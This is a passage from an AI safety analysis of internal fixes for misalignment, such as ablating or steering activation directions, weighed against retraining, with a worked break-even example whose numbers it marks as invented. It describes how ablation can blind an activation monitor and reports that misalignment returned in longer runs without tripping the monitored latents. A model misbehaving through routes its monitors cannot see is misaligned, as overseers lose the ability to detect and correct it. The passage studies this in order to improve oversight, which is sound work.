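Ablating a direction can also remove a warning signal. A developer could monitor the activations' component along a direction, such as the toxic persona latent found by Wang and colleagues, for early warning of misbehavior. Once the developer ablates that direction, the monitor reads zero for every prompt, whether or not the model is about to misbehave. Subtraction is less damaging because it lowers every reading by the same α, which the developer can add back. If the developer ablates at only one layer, they can still take the reading just before the ablation step.

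Fixes applied during training create a harder problem, because the model can learn to misbehave without using the monitored directions. In the longer runs by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, misalignment returned while the penalty on the blocked latents stayed near zero, so a monitor on those latents would have given no warning. Wang and Veitch similarly argue, about localization in general, that changes in unrelated parts of a model can alter the behavior a monitor is supposed to track.

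A developer could set aside some directions for monitoring and never use them in a fix. The best direction for detecting a trait may differ from the best one for changing it, which would make this easier. When the diagnosis is doubtful, it may be better to use the direction only for monitoring. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, for example, the signal that had failed to correct medical answers helped decide when the model should decline to answer.

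### Can the developer undo the mistake?

Defenders of internal fixes can reply that many of these harms are temporary, because a developer can switch off steering or ablation at any time and get the original model back. Even a needless fix during training may do little damage, since preventative steering on harmless data barely changed MMLU scores and did not make the model evil.

Being able to switch the fix off is an advantage over publishing edited weights, which the developer can't recall. But the developer will switch off a useless fix only after noticing that it is useless. If the fix has improved the test scores or stopped the monitor from raising alerts, they may never check whether it works. Switching it off also doesn't undo harm that the model has already caused.

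The test on harmless data covered only one model and did not measure refusal, which preventative steering can change. It also assumed that the developer had chosen the right direction to steer. Developers should keep a copy of the earlier weights if they can, because it makes training-time fixes nearly as easy to reverse as steering.

### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an internal fix removes 90% of the misbehavior if the diagnosis is right and none if it is wrong, while retraining removes 70% either way. If p is the probability that the diagnosis is right, the internal fix removes 90p percent on average. It beats retraining when

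90p > 70, or p > 0.78

A developer who is 60% sure should therefore retrain, since the internal fix would remove only 54% on average.

Reversibility lowers this threshold. Suppose that a developer who notices the failure can switch off the fix and retrain, but loses 10 points to delay and damage, which leaves a benefit of 60. False assurance raises the threshold. If the developer doesn't notice, they may give the model more access or less supervision than they would have given a model they knew to be misaligned. Call the extra harm f, measured in the same points, and let d be the probability of noticing. The average value of the internal fix when the diagnosis is wrong is then

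X = 60d − f(1 − d)

and the break-even probability is (70 − X)/(90 − X).

| Chance of noticing a failed fix, d | Extra harm from false assurance, f | Diagnosis must be more likely right than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 78% |
| 0% | 60 | 87% |
| 20% | 60 | 84% |
| 50% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 60 | 78% |
| 90% | 60 | 52% |
| 100% | Any | 33% |

If a developer has an even chance of noticing the error and f = 60, the benefit of reversibility and the harm of false assurance cancel out. A developer who always notices the error can reasonably try an internal fix that will probably fail, because they lose little by trying.

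The example may overestimate how well retraining works. If standard tests miss conditional misalignment and retraining removes only 50%, the threshold falls from 78% to 56%. The example may also underestimate internal fixes, since an edit can work for reasons other than the diagnosis. If the fix removes 30% even when the diagnosis is wrong, the threshold falls from 78% to 67%. The developer could also use both methods, although their side effects might add up.

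No published study appears to measure how often such diagnoses are right, so a developer can only guess at p. The developer can more easily improve the chance of noticing a failure, for example by testing with cues from the training data and keeping an independent monitor. With f = 60, raising that chance from 20% to 90% lowers the threshold from 84% to 52%. If the chance stayed at 20% but the fix always worked when the diagnosis was right, the threshold would fall only to 78%.
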